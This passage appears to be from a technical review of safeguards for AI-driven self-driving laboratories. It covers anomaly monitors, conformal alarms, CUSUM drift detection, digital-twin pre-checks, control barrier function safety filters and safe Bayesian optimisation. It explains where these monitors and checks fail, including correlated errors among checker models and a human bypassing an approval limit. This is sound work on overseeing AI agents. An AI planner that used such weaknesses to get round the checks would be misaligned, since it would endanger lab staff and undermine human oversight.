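Looking up the literature gives a check some independence, but the result depends on what the agent finds. All 20 copies of the agent used the key paper on these particles when reference files were attached, but only a quarter found it when they had to search for themselves. Half of the searching copies found a different paper, which reported that SDS severely reduced hydrogen production in a similar system. Only four of the 20 then proposed any mixture with SDS, compared with 14 when the files were attached.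 Every winning recipe contained SDS, so relying on a real publication led the agent away from the right answer.

Even a checker from another developer can make some of the same mistakes. The Decoder shows results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok-4 and GPT-5 on two sets of chemistry questions. On the easier set, about making porous materials called metal-organic frameworks, the models answered most questions correctly, yet all four missed some of the same ones. If each model were wrong on one question in five and their errors were independent, all four would fail together on only one question in 625. All four also often failed the same question on the harder set, about the properties of metal complexes, but this is weaker evidence because it would happen fairly often by chance when most answers are wrong.

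Ríos-García and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label the reasoning steps in their agents' runs, including runs by agents built on the same model. When labeling those runs, the model may have missed the same things it missed while doing the tasks.

The most useful checks use information the agent did not produce, so laboratories also check an agent's commands with separate software. For the platinum salt, a program that calculates the platinum content from the chemical formula would have been enough to flag the first batch before the robot mixed anything.

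## Detecting that something has changed

A monitor watches data or equipment and raises alarms, but does not choose experiments. It usually converts each observation to a numerical score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. A more sensitive threshold catches more faults but causes more false alarms.

A monitor can only detect changes in what it measures. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish a system's operating envelope from the smaller region that its model has learned. A road-sign detector built for Europe may fail on a Chinese sign, which is outside its envelope. It may also fail on a rare European sign that appears in few training images, but an envelope check would not flag that sign because it is inside the envelope.

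Hodge and colleagues also describe covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same. A blurred camera can cause this, and so can a program that sends temperatures in Fahrenheit to one that expects Celsius. An ageing reagent causes the opposite problem. The recipe stays the same but its true yield changes, so a monitor that looked only at recipes would miss the change.

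### Distance from the training data

One kind of score measures how much a new observation differs from normal ones. Setty and colleagues built a monitor that uses such a score for the OT-2, a low-cost pipetting robot that cannot sense whether liquid has entered the tip. A webcam films the pipette, and for each well the software takes four frames, which show the tip drawing up liquid, carrying it, dispensing it and moving away. The software crops each frame to the tip and shrinks it to 48 × 48 greyscale pixels, so the four frames together give a list x of 9,216 brightness values for each well.

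A method called principal component analysis then finds the main patterns of variation among 26 normal wells. Fifteen patterns account for 97.7% of the variation. For a new well, the software combines the average normal well with these patterns to make the closest approximation it can, x̂. The score is the squared error that remains:

s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)².

If liquid stays in the tip after dispensing, the patterns from normal wells reproduce the images poorly and the score rises. The method needs no examples of failures, but it needs the right number of patterns. With 25 patterns, the model can reproduce all 26 training wells almost exactly, so the threshold falls nearly to zero and any new well looks abnormal.

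The threshold also has to change with the lighting. The average score of normal wells was about 0.014 on one day and 0.028 on another. The software therefore recalibrates on the first six wells of each run, which contain standards or controls. It calculates their median score and the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a score from that median. Later wells pass if their score differs from the median by no more than 0.7 times this deviation. At least half of the six calibration wells fall outside this narrow range, so the software uses the score only to select wells for a closer look. A vision-language model, which can interpret images, then determines whether the robot pauses.

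Recalibration assumes that the first wells are normal. The median can tolerate one bad well, but if the pipette has leaked since the start of the run, later wells will be compared with wells filled by a leaking pipette. Distance measures how unusual an observation is, not how wrong the result is. A harmless new material can have a high distance, and a model can be wrong about a sample that closely resembles its training data.

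### Disagreement among models

Another approach is to train several models and use the spread of their predictions as the score. Gusev, Kline and colleagues (2025) did this in *Machine learning anomaly detection of automated HPLC experiments in the cloud laboratory* to decide which records an expert should examine. They trained five models to estimate the probability that a record from a chemical analysis showed an air bubble. The expert reviewed the 213 records in which the five probabilities had a standard deviation of at least 0.1, along with 287 in which the models agreed that a bubble was likely. The published totals imply that at least 187 of the 213 disputed records contained bubbles, so disagreement was a useful sign of a fault.

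This method assumes that the models make different mistakes. Models trained on the same incomplete data can give the same wrong answer, and so could the 100 versions of A-Lab's network.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describes a method called PAGER for models that predict numbers, such as surrogate models. Because low uncertainty does not always mean low risk, PAGER combines the model's uncertainty with a second score, intended to reveal inconsistencies that the uncertainty alone does not capture. On benchmark data, it consistently outperformed methods based only on uncertainty. PAGER estimates risk without knowing the right answer, so it can reduce the number of confident mistakes that go unnoticed but cannot guarantee finding them all. Comparing a prediction with a measurement tests it directly, but this only helps if the instrument works.

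### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns almost any score into an alarm with a known limit on false alarms. The laboratory first collects n normal runs that it did not use to build the score. For each new run, it calculates

p = (1 + number of normal runs with a score at least as high) / (n + 1),

and raises an alarm if p is no greater than a chosen rate α. With 199 normal runs and α = 2%, an alarm requires that at most three of them score as high as the new run. If the new run is also normal and comes from the same conditions, the chance of a false alarm is at most 2%, whatever the distribution of the scores. The same idea can put an interval around a surrogate's prediction, using the sizes of its past errors as scores.

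With n normal runs, the smallest possible value of p is 1/(n + 1), so a low false-alarm rate requires many runs. Six calibration wells could not guarantee a rate below one in seven, and guaranteeing 1% requires at least 99.

The guarantee does not cover missed faults. A score that ignores temperature would still have the promised false-alarm rate, but it could miss an overheated reactor. The guarantee also requires the normal runs and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. A planner breaks this assumption when it chooses experiments unlike the earlier ones. Intervals can then become much too narrow, as they did for Zhang's droplet model.

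### Drift that builds up slowly

A lamp that dims by 2% may never produce a single reading strange enough for an alarm. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, detects such changes by adding up small deviations over time. To detect a fall, it starts from S₀ = 0 and updates a running total after each reading:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (μ − xₜ) − k).

Here xₜ is the latest reading, μ is the normal average, and k is an allowance for noise. The total grows while readings stay more than k below μ, and otherwise falls back towards zero. An alarm sounds when the total exceeds a threshold h. A second total, which uses (xₜ − μ) instead of (μ − xₜ), detects a rise.

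Suppose a fluorescent reference sample normally reads 1.00, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the laboratory sets k = 0.01 and h = 0.10. If the lamp dims by 2%, each reading adds 0.01 to the CUSUM total on average, so the alarm sounds after about ten readings. A simpler rule, which triggers the alarm when one reading falls three standard deviations below normal, would take about 44 readings on average. If the lamp doesn't dim, the CUSUM gives a false alarm about once in 930 readings.

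These figures assume independent, normally distributed errors and a correct value for μ. If the room warms and cools slowly, the errors in neighbouring readings will fall in the same direction and cause more false alarms. CUSUM can miss a brief glitch and is slow to detect a shift smaller than k. It cannot detect a fault that was already present when the laboratory measured μ.

The test also needs a measurement that should stay constant, such as one from a reference sample. A campaign's own yields are unsuitable because the planner keeps changing the recipe and the yields should improve. The laboratory could instead test the differences between measured and predicted yields, but if the surrogate is refitted to drifting data, its predictions will gradually follow the drift and the differences will shrink. Reference samples avoid both problems but use instrument time. If only every tenth run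 is a reference, detecting the 2% change takes about 100 runs, and detecting a shift three times as large takes about 26.

### Bubbles in a cloud laboratory

Gusev and colleagues trained their models for high-performance liquid chromatography, or HPLC. In this method, a pump pushes a liquid sample through a packed column, the components emerge at different times, and a detector records them as peaks. An air bubble in the tubing can shift, distort or remove a peak, so a compound that is present may seem to be missing. Some runs use up the whole sample, leaving nothing for a repeat.

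Bubbles also leave a characteristic pattern in the pump's pressure, which the monitor examines. The data came from Emerald Cloud Lab, which runs experiments for remote users, and covered about 25,000 past runs. Labelling them all would have taken too long, so an expert reviewed some and found 93 with bubbles. The researchers added ten times as many runs chosen at random and treated them as normal, because they expected bubbles in only about 1% of runs. Models trained on this set selected more runs for the expert to review, which raised the number of known bubble cases to 567, and another round raised it to 700. The researchers trained the final neural network on those 700 runs and 7,000 others treated as normal, only 261 of which the expert had checked.

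The researchers then tested the network on 967 new runs, each labelled by an expert. The network's labels matched the expert's in 96% of cases. Its F1 score, which combines the share of bubbles caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.92. These figures imply that about a quarter of the test runs had bubbles, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would have been right about 75% of the time. Most of the errors involved ambiguous changes in pressure. Loose fittings, empty solvent bottles and failing pumps also disturb the pressure, and the network has no separate category for them.

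The network scores a run after its data reach the laboratory's database, so it can mark a result as doubtful before anyone relies on it, but it cannot save the sample.

### Watching the robot with a camera

Setty and colleagues tested their distance score on plates they had left out when fitting the model. It flagged 23 of 36 deliberate failures (64%) but also 6 of 10 normal wells. They report that 79% of the alarms were correct, but flagging every well would have given 78%, because 36 of the 46 test wells were faulty. Ten normal wells are too few for a precise false-alarm rate. The failures still tended to have higher scores, so much of the difficulty probably came from setting each plate's threshold from a single normal well.

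The score detected larger errors more reliably. It detected all three cases in which the pipette dispensed a quarter of the liquid, but only one of three in which it dispensed three quarters. The score detected only one of six air bubbles.

In live tests, the vision-language model examined the wells that the score had selected. The combined system caught a missing tip in all five trials, and incomplete dispensing in three of five trials with red dye and three of five with yellow. When the vision-language model examined every well, it caught all ten dye failures. With water, the combined system caught none of five failures, and the model caught only one when it examined every well. Water is almost invisible in a clear tip, and many laboratory reagents are equally transparent.

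Examining every well did not always help. When a tip had never drawn up any liquid, detection fell from three trials in five to two. An empty tip looks normal after dispensing, but the distance score also used the earlier frame, when the tip should have been full.

*A VLM-based Method for Visual Anomaly Detection in Robotic Scientific Laboratories* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a vision-language model could detect larger mistakes, such as a missing container. The 1,001 test images came from a robotic laboratory making silicone, and about half showed something wrong. With only a general description of the experiment, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was right 41.6% of the time. When the instructions also described the current step, what to check and what would count as abnormal, its accuracy rose to 79.2%.

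Lin and colleagues report that the model, when given full instructions, had a false-alarm rate of 16.8% and a missed-anomaly rate of 3.0%. These must be shares of all images, because they add up to 100% with the accuracy and the 1.0% of uncertain answers. If half of the test images were normal, the model raised a false alarm on about a third of those and missed about 6% of the abnormal ones. Newer models may do better, but this one benefited from detailed instructions, and nobody can describe in advance every way an experiment might go wrong under unfamiliar conditions.

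Even a correct alarm may not give enough information to fix the problem. *LabRobFail* therefore also tests whether models can locate a failure, identify its type, judge its severity and plan a correction.

### Ten faults in 2,000 runs

When faults are rare, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of a campaign's 2,000 runs are faulty, and the monitor detects 95% of faults (its sensitivity) and passes 98% of normal runs (its specificity).

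On average, the detector catches 9.5 of the 10 faults, but it also flags about 40 (2%) of the 1,990 normal runs. Only 19% of the roughly 49 alarms are therefore real faults.

Raising the sensitivity to 100% would hardly change this, since it would add only half a correct alarm. Raising the specificity to 99.8% would reduce the false alarms to about four, and 70% of alarms would then be real. Alternatively, if a second check had the first check's original error rates and made independent mistakes, 92% of the alarms raised by both would be real. The improvement would be much smaller if both checks responded to the same harmless oddity.

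The chromatography monitor's alarms would also be less reliable if bubbles were rarer. If its errors in the test were evenly split between misses and false alarms, it caught about 92% of bubbles and wrongly flagged about 2.7% of normal runs, so about 92% of its alarms were correct. With the same error rates, only about 26% of its alarms would be correct if 1% of runs had bubbles, as the researchers originally expected.

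A single alarm would then be weak evidence, but many scores from the same instrument can still be useful. This monitor would flag about 4 of every 100 runs on an instrument with bubbles in 1% of its runs, and about 25 of every 100 on an instrument with bubbles in a quarter of its runs. Gusev and colleagues compared eight instruments with at least 100 runs each and found that one had noticeably higher scores. That finding led staff to discover faulty check valves, which prevent liquid from flowing backwards through the pump. After staff replaced the valves, high scores became less common.

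The laboratory also tests its instruments weekly or monthly with known standards, but bubbles are intermittent and usually have no appreciable effect on what these tests measure. Gusev and colleagues conclude that their monitor appears more sensitive to this kind of fault than these tests, although the evidence comes from one repaired instrument. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) of the scores might have revealed the change sooner than a comparison of 100 runs.

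### A broken instrument or a surprising result?

An unusual product in a laboratory may be what the researchers were looking for, whereas in a factory it is usually a defect. False alarms are also more likely for unfamiliar materials, so software that deletes every flagged result could remove discoveries along with errors.

Raw data can help to distinguish a failed reaction from a faulty measurement. In a flow-chemistry campaign that Möller and colleagues ran with La Agente Óptima, a robot pumped reagents through tubing under a lamp to attach a trifluoromethyl group, which contains fluorine, to a molecule. A nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) instrument then measured the yield from the height and width of the product's fluorine peak. The first completed run returned a yield of exactly zero, and the software marked the analysis as passed. Either the reaction had made no product, or the software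 had missed the peak.

When the operator prompted it, Óptima downloaded the raw spectrum. It confirmed that the instrument had run the intended fluorine measurement, which was worth checking because an earlier attempt had probably requested the wrong type. The spectrum had a strong peak at −76.5 parts per million (ppm) on a scale that reflects an atom's chemical surroundings. This peak probably came from the fluorine-containing reagent or something derived from it. Between −61 and −55 ppm, where the product should have appeared, the highest point was less than 4% as tall as that peak and looked like noise.

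The strong peak served as an unplanned control, since it showed that the sample had reached the instrument and that the instrument could detect fluorine. The zero therefore probably meant that the sample contained no product. But the spectrum could not show why, because a failed lamp or an empty catalyst bottle could have produced a similar one.

The operator had also asked Óptima to stop the campaign if five or six runs in a row gave no peak or no yield, and Óptima set the limit at five. Such a streak is more suspicious when recipes rarely fail to give product. In the final record of this campaign, 2 of 23 runs had zero yield. If zeros occurred at random at that rate, the chance of five in a row anywhere in the campaign would be below one in 10,000. In a human-directed campaign on the same reaction, 27 of 50 runs had zero yield. At that rate, about two in three campaigns of 50 runs would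 contain such a streak by chance. Streaks are even more likely if the planner tests several similar recipes in a row.

The rule also failed to stop a series of results that a technician later judged unreliable. Runs 23, 24 and 26 had zero yield, but run 25 had a yield of 45.8% and reset the count. The three zeros entered the optimiser's record as valid results. The technician advised discarding everything from the first attempt at run 22 onwards, and the campaign resumed with refilled reagent stocks. The refill suggests that the reagents may have been at fault, but Möller and colleagues do not establish the cause.

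A CUSUM would have kept some of the evidence that the reset erased. If each zero added 0.7 to the running total and any other yield subtracted 0.3, the total over runs 23 to 26 would have been 0.7, 1.4, 1.1 and 1.8, while the count of consecutive zeros was 1, 2, 0 and 1. Whether 1.8 would trigger an alarm depends on the threshold, which the laboratory should choose before the campaign.

Repeated runs also gave useful but incomplete evidence. The NMR software rejected any product peak wider than 0.2 ppm. One recipe gave a yield of 25.0% with a peak that was too wide, then 48.5% with an acceptable one. Another gave 27.0% and 25.7% with peaks that were too wide, then 45.1% with an acceptable one. Without the width check, the 27.0% and 25.7% yields could have seemed to confirm each other.

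The table compares what four checks would show after an unexpected yield of zero, assuming that each check works as intended.

| Cause of the zero | Repeat the recipe | Run a recipe that worked before | Measure a known sample of the product | Measure the new sample on a second instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary measurement fault | Product appears | Normal yield | Normal reading | Product appears |
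| Lasting instrument fault | Zero again | Low or zero yield | Wrong reading | Product appears |
| Spoiled reagent or failed lamp | Zero again | Low or zero yield | Normal reading | No product |
| Recipe makes no product | Zero again | Normal yield | Normal reading | No product |

If a repeat also gives zero, running an earlier recipe and measuring a known sample can distinguish the other three causes. The second instrument shows whether the product is present, but not why it might be missing.

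The earlier recipe has to use the same reagents and equipment as the suspicious run. The first completed run, which had zero yield, used the organic catalyst 4CzIPN, while most of the later successful runs used a ruthenium compound. Repeating a ruthenium run would have tested the lamp but not the 4CzIPN stock. A second instrument should not share a sampling line with the first, because a blocked line would affect both. A known sample needs only a measurement, while a full run on this platform took about an hour, so the known sample would usually be the quickest check to try first.

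## Checks before an experiment and hard limits during it

Some safeguards restrict what the equipment can do, whatever the planner proposes, whereas a monitor raises an alarm only after something has changed, and somebody still has to act on it. The simplest of these safeguards is an interlock, a device or fixed rule that blocks an action unless a safety condition holds. For example, a switch can cut power to a heater when the cooling water stops flowing. More elaborate safeguards simulate each command before the robot executes it, limit how fast a reactor may approach a dangerous temperature, or confine the planner to experiments that a model predicts will be safe.

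### The operating envelope as a list of constraints

Software can enforce an operating envelope only if somebody has written it in a form that software can check. *Safe-SDL* describes the state of the laboratory as a list x of temperatures, pressures, positions, stocks and steps completed. The envelope C is the set of states that satisfy every constraint:

C = {x : cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m}.

For a reactor that must not exceed 100 °C, the constraint function is c(x) = T − 100, and a pressure limit has the same form. For a 50 ml vessel, c(x) is the volume of the contents minus 50. For a robot arm, it is the required clearance minus the actual distance to the nearest obstacle. For chemical compatibility, which is not a quantity, the software can set c(x) to 1 if a vessel would contain two incompatible substances and to 0 otherwise.

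A reactor that must stay below 100 °C is still within its limit at 99 °C, but if it is heating quickly, it may be too late to keep it there. *Safe-SDL* therefore also defines a safety envelope, the region from which it can guarantee that the system stays within its limits.

A device's operating limits may not be safe for its contents. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a heater description that accepts any target from 4 to 150 °C. Acetone boils at 56 °C, so a command to heat a sealed vial of it to 120 °C would pass this check and could burst the vial. The envelope needs separate limits for the contents, and people have to anticipate which ones are needed. In the Ginkgo campaign, the validation program accepted an impossible recipe because nobody had written a rule against it.

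Laboratories already have many safety rules, but they are in manuals written for people. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to translate such rules into automatic checks. For example, one rule forbids mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, because the mixture releases chlorine gas. The resulting check blocks any pour or transfer that would combine the two. In simulated laboratory tasks, the rate of unsafe events was 23.8% with the best version of the translator and 39.5% with the untrained model. Checks were active in both cases, so the difference measures translation quality, not the benefit of having checks. On rules from unfamiliar sources, the best version reproduced a rule's exact condition only 23% of the time, so a person should review each translated rule before the laboratory relies on it.

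### Request, simulate, test, execute

*Safe-SDL* proposes that every physical operation pass through a fixed sequence, which it calls CRUTD after the first five stages.

1. Create: the planner requests a change, such as adding catalyst to a reactor, and the software logs the request with the reasoning behind it.
2. Read: the software locks the equipment so that no other process can use it, and records the current sensor readings.
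3. Undergo: a digital twin, a simulation of the laboratory kept in step with its real state, runs the operation from start to finish.
4. Test: the software checks the whole simulated path against the constraints, because a reaction can overheat briefly and still end at a safe temperature.
5. Do: the equipment carries out the command, and the software stops it if the readings depart significantly from the simulation.
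6. Confirm: the software compares the result with the intended state and releases the locks.

A failure during testing or execution aborts the operation, and the software logs the failure and rolls back what it can. The paper illustrates the sequence with a planner that requests injecting all the catalyst at once. The digital twin predicts a spike to 300 °C, the software rejects the request, and the planner proposes adding the catalyst in drops over 30 minutes, which passes. The paper calls this a documented case but does not identify the reaction or the reactor, so the example is more useful for explaining the scheme than for judging how well it works.

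The scheme is based on database transactions, in which a bank transfer either completes or leaves both accounts unchanged. Physical operations often lack this property. If the software aborts before execution, nothing has happened. Once execution begins, it can close a valve, return a plate to its shelf or cool a reactor, but it cannot separate mixed reagents, recover a sample that an instrument has consumed, restore a protein that heat has destroyed or undo the contamination of a culture. Zhang and colleagues propose marking irreversible operations as "non-compensable" in each device's description, so that the software can require higher-level approval or forbid automatic retries. A laboratory can also divide a protocol so that each irreversible step gets its own check, based on fresh readings.

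Fresh readings matter because a command can become unsafe between approval and execution. Yang and colleagues, who described the drifting incubator, point out that the metal parts of a plate sealer can stay hot after use. A correct instruction to hand over the plate is then dangerous until the parts have cooled. *LabEvolver* (2026) checks every action against the current state just before the robot performs it. Its software tests whether the command is well formed, fits the progress of the experiment, and is physically feasible. For example, it would not let a robot arm pick up a pH meter while holding a test tube.

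These checks are useful only if the planner cannot bypass them. In *PUDA* (2026), an agent can choose a named command and supply its parameters, but during an experiment it cannot rewrite the code that moves the hardware, which people review beforehand. The agent therefore cannot invent a new way to drive a pump, although it could still specify the wrong volume.

### What a digital twin leaves out

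Google researchers tested this kind of check on a real pipetting robot. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, a digital twin that tracks the position of every object, the volume in every well, the state of every pipette tip and the time elapsed. Before the robot acts, VERID runs the agent's commands on a copy of the current state, which can catch attempts to draw liquid from an empty well or to pipette into a plate that still has its lid on.

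In one experiment, an agent tried to lower all eight pipette tips into a trough of dye. The tips span at least 72.0 mm but the trough is 71.2 mm long, so VERID rejected the move before the tips could hit the wall. The agent mixed the dye with seven tips instead, and VERID accepted the new plan.

The accepted plan caused a different error. Mixing left a film of concentrated dye inside the seven tips, and the film later washed into the wells, adding 4.9 microlitres, about 41% more dye than intended. The eighth tip had stayed dry and delivered the right amount, but it appeared faulty because its wells were paler. The agent found the cause when it repeated the mixing with a different tip left dry and the apparent fault moved to that tip. VERID could not have predicted the problem because it tracks volumes and positions but does not model films of liquid on plastic.

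In another experiment, an agent used the robot to dilute dyes twofold in each of 11 steps. The commands were valid, but the pipette tips were at the bottom of the wells, where dense dye collected and the flat floor partly blocked some of the tips. For three of the four dyes, each step diluted the liquid only 1.4- to 1.5-fold. At a factor of 1.45, 11 steps would give a 60-fold dilution instead of the intended 2,048-fold. The agent suspected poor mixing, and a person found the full explanation on video. Raising the tips by 1.5 mm and improving the mixing increased the average factor to between 1.92 and 1.99.

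All these experiments used dyes and water, so they could not test VERID's rules against hazardous combinations of chemicals. Simulating chemistry is harder than tracking volumes, because the twin has to predict how much heat a reaction releases and how fast. *Safe-SDL* recommends fast, simplified models for routine operations and detailed physical models for dangerous ones. For new reactions, it says the laboratory may have to rely on cautious assumptions until somebody has measured how the reaction behaves.

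### Twelve requests refused or deferred

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes such checks in ordinary use, in a campaign led from the University of Toronto. An agent operated an instrument that separates the components of a sample and measures their masses. People had prepared 28 wells, 24 with reactions and four as controls, to find out which oxidant produced the most of a dye. Before switching the agent on, a researcher approved the method, the injection volume, the wells and the number of injections. The agent chose the order of measurement and which wells to repeat.

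The agent made 465 tool calls, and the software refused or deferred 12 requests. Six were duplicates, either identical calls or requests to measure a well already in the queue. Two would have created a second campaign for the same experiment, two came while another session was using the instrument, one came when the queue was full, and one before the researcher had enabled the agent. All 12 occurred in the first 52 minutes. Later the agent worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher and submitted 13 wells.

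A duplicate here would only have wasted an injection, but the same kind of check could stop a robot from adding a reagent twice after a timeout. Möller and colleagues use similar rules on their flow-chemistry robot, which does not start a campaign until a technician has completed the setup. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that none of the Toronto checks assessed whether an experiment was chemically hazardous. Nobody used the emergency stop.

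People also bypassed one of the limits. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new number went directly into the database without a second approval. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, so the original limit would have been enough, but changing a temperature limit the same way could matter much more.

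### How a control barrier function works

Even if a plan passes its checks before execution, the reactor might not follow it. A control barrier function limits the equipment throughout the experiment. It starts from a function h(x) that measures the distance to the limit, positive on the safe side and zero at the boundary. For a reactor that must not exceed 100 °C, h = 100 − T.

The method needs a model of how the state changes:

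dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here f(x) is the change that happens without any control, such as a reaction heating itself, u is the control, such as heater power, and g(x) is the effect of the control. The rate at which the distance to the limit changes is then

dh/dt = ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u,

where ∇h describes how h depends on each part of the state. The safety condition is

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

with γ a positive constant. The system may approach the limit, but the closer it gets, the more slowly it must move. To see why this is enough, multiply both sides by e^(γt) and rearrange. The condition becomes d(e^(γt)h)/dt ≥ 0, so e^(γt)h never decreases and h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt). If h starts positive, it stays positive. A function h qualifies as a control barrier function only if some available control satisfies the condition in every safe state.

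The planner does not have to know any of this. It asks for a control u_AI, and a program called a safety filter finds the permitted control closest to it:

u* = the u that minimises ‖u − u_AI‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh.

If the request is already safe, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise it makes the smallest correction that satisfies the condition.

Suppose the reactor is at 90 °C, which is 10 °C below the limit, and γ is 0.1 per minute. The temperature may then rise by at most 0.1 × 10 = 1 °C per minute. If the model includes 0.2 °C per minute of self-heating from the reaction, the heater may add up to 0.8 °C per minute. A planned heating rate of 0.5 °C per minute is therefore left unchanged, while a planned rate of 2 °C per minute is reduced to 0.8.

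The constant γ sets how early the filter intervenes. At 90 °C, a γ of 0.05 would allow a rise of 0.5 °C per minute, while a γ of 1 would allow 10 °C per minute. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes the equivalent choice for software that acts at intervals. At the most permissive setting, the filter requires only that the next state be safe, so the reactor could go from 90 °C to 100 °C in one step.

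### When a reaction releases more heat than expected

If an unfamiliar reaction actually heats the reactor by 1.5 °C per minute, it exceeds the permitted 1 °C per minute even with the heater off. The filter still uses the modelled value of 0.2 °C per minute, so it allows the heater to add more heat.

| Temperature | Permitted rise per minute | Heating the filter allows | Actual rise per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
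| 90 °C | 1.0 °C | 0.8 °C | 2.3 °C |
| 95 °C | 0.5 °C | 0.3 °C | 1.8 °C |
| 98 °C | 0.2 °C | 0 | 1.5 °C |
| 99 °C | 0.1 °C | 0 | 1.5 °C |

The reactor would pass 100 °C after 6.7 minutes with the heater off from the start, and after 5.6 minutes with the filter allowing as much heat as it does in the table. The mathematics is correct, but the proof applies only to the modelled reactor.

This reactor would be unsafe even if the model were right. Above 98 °C, the reaction alone raises the temperature by 0.2 °C per minute, which is faster than the filter permits, and the filter cannot slow it because the heater is already off. If the reactor has no cooling and loses no heat to the room, it passes 100 °C ten minutes after reaching 98 °C. The function h = 100 − T is therefore not a valid control barrier function for a reactor that has only a heater.

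Adding a cooler makes the filter's condition achievable, but the wrong model still causes an overshoot. If the planner keeps commanding more heat, the filter sets the control to 0.1 × (100 − T) − 0.2, where a negative value means cooling. The temperature stops rising at 113 °C, where the cooling equals the true self-heating of 1.5. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows more generally that, under a disturbance, the method keeps the system within an enlarged version of the safe region. Raising γ to 1 would reduce the overshoot to 1.3 °C but would also allow much faster heating at lower temperatures.

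A safety margin compensates for the overshoot by lowering the filter's limit. With γ at 0.1, the limit would have to be 87 °C to keep this reactor at or below 100 °C, and choosing that number requires knowing how wrong the model could be. Without cooling, a margin would give extra time but would not stop the reaction.

A robust filter allows for possible error in its condition by assuming the worst plausible self-heating. If that is 1.5 °C per minute, the filter requires the cooler to remove at least 0.5 °C per minute at 90 °C and the full 1.5 °C per minute at 100 °C, and the reactor stays within its limit. If the designers had assumed a worst case of 0.8 °C per minute, the filter would still have allowed heating at 90 °C. The worst case must also cover the hottest permitted state. As a rule of thumb, reaction rates double with every 10 °C, so a reaction that heats itself by 1.5 °C per minute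 at 90 °C could reach 3 °C per minute at 100 °C, and the cooler must be able to match that.

Many reactors have a jacket of hot fluid, so turning off the heater does not immediately change how fast the contents warm up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that the basic condition cannot be enforced where the control does not directly affect the rate of change of h, and refers to extended versions for such systems. Limits can also conflict. Adding cold solvent might keep a reactor cool but overfill it, and then no control satisfies both limits. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, show how to check for this in advance when the system's equations are linear. Their examples include an aircraft but no chemical reactor, and the heat released by a reaction is usually far from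 linear.

### Choosing only experiments believed to be safe

A control barrier function needs a model of the equipment's behaviour, which may not exist for a new reaction. Safe Bayesian optimisation learns from the experiments themselves. The best-known method is SafeOpt, which dates from 2015. A surrogate model predicts a safety quantity for each untried experiment, such as the highest temperature the reactor will reach, along with its uncertainty. The planner may choose an experiment x only if

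μ(x) + βσ(x) ≤ the limit,

where μ(x) is the prediction, σ(x) is its standard deviation and β sets the degree of caution. With a limit of 100 °C and β = 2, an experiment with a predicted peak of 88 °C is allowed if the standard deviation is 4 °C but not if it is 7 °C. The planner begins with at least one experiment that people know to be safe. Each new result reduces the uncertainty nearby, and the permitted region can expand.

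Expected improvement, a common way to choose experiments in Bayesian optimisation, gives uncertain experiments higher scores, while SafeOpt excludes them until nearby results have reduced the uncertainty. SafeOpt may therefore never reach a good region if the route to it passes through unsafe experiments.

The protection depends on the surrogate's assumptions, especially the length scale. Suppose a recipe with 10% reagent peaks at 80 °C. The surrogate treats that measurement as exact, has a prior mean of 80 °C and a prior standard deviation of 20 °C, and uses the same correlation formula as in the ethanol example. With β = 2, it permits recipes up to 5.4 percentage points away if the length scale is 10 points, and up to 16 points away if the length scale is 30. If the true peak rises by 2 °C for each extra point of reagent, the permitted recipes could reach 91 °C with the shorter length scale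 and 112 °C with the longer one. *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2022) shows the same failure in a synthetic example, where too long a length scale leads the planner to an unsafe point.

A sudden runaway is particularly hard for such a model to predict, because the temperature may change little over many recipes and then rise sharply. Faulty thermometers are also a problem. If the thermometer reads 10 °C low, every prediction will tend to be about 10 °C low, and the surrogate's uncertainty estimates will not reflect the error.

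In theory, a correct choice of β guarantees safety with high probability. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, report that, as far as they know, all earlier implementations used an unsupported value instead, usually a constant such as 2, and so lost the guarantee. The correct value depends on the norm of the unknown function, which measures how strongly the function varies relative to the surrogate's assumptions. Engineers currently have no reliable way to find an upper bound on this norm from what they know about a system. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), a bound that is too low easily leads to unsafe experiments, while one that is too high can leave the planner stuck at its starting point. The laboratory also cannot tune these settings by trial and error, because even the first trials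 must be safe.

Fiedler and colleagues propose a method called LoSBO, which replaces the norm with a limit on how steeply the safety quantity can change. Suppose the peak temperature must stay below 100 °C, it can rise by at most 3 °C for each point of reagent, and the thermometer is accurate to within 1 °C. After a reading of 80 °C, the planner may change the reagent by up to (100 − 81)/3 = 6.3 points. An engineer can understand and question the steepness limit and the thermometer's accuracy more easily than a norm. For an unfamiliar reaction, though, the maximum steepness may be unknown.

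*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates the norm from data, aiming to overestimate it, and reports successful simulations and real-world experiments. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) controls how often violations occur rather than trying to avoid them all. One of its tests allowed violations in up to 30% of experiments. A laboratory might accept that rate for spoiled samples, but not for reactions that could burst a vessel.

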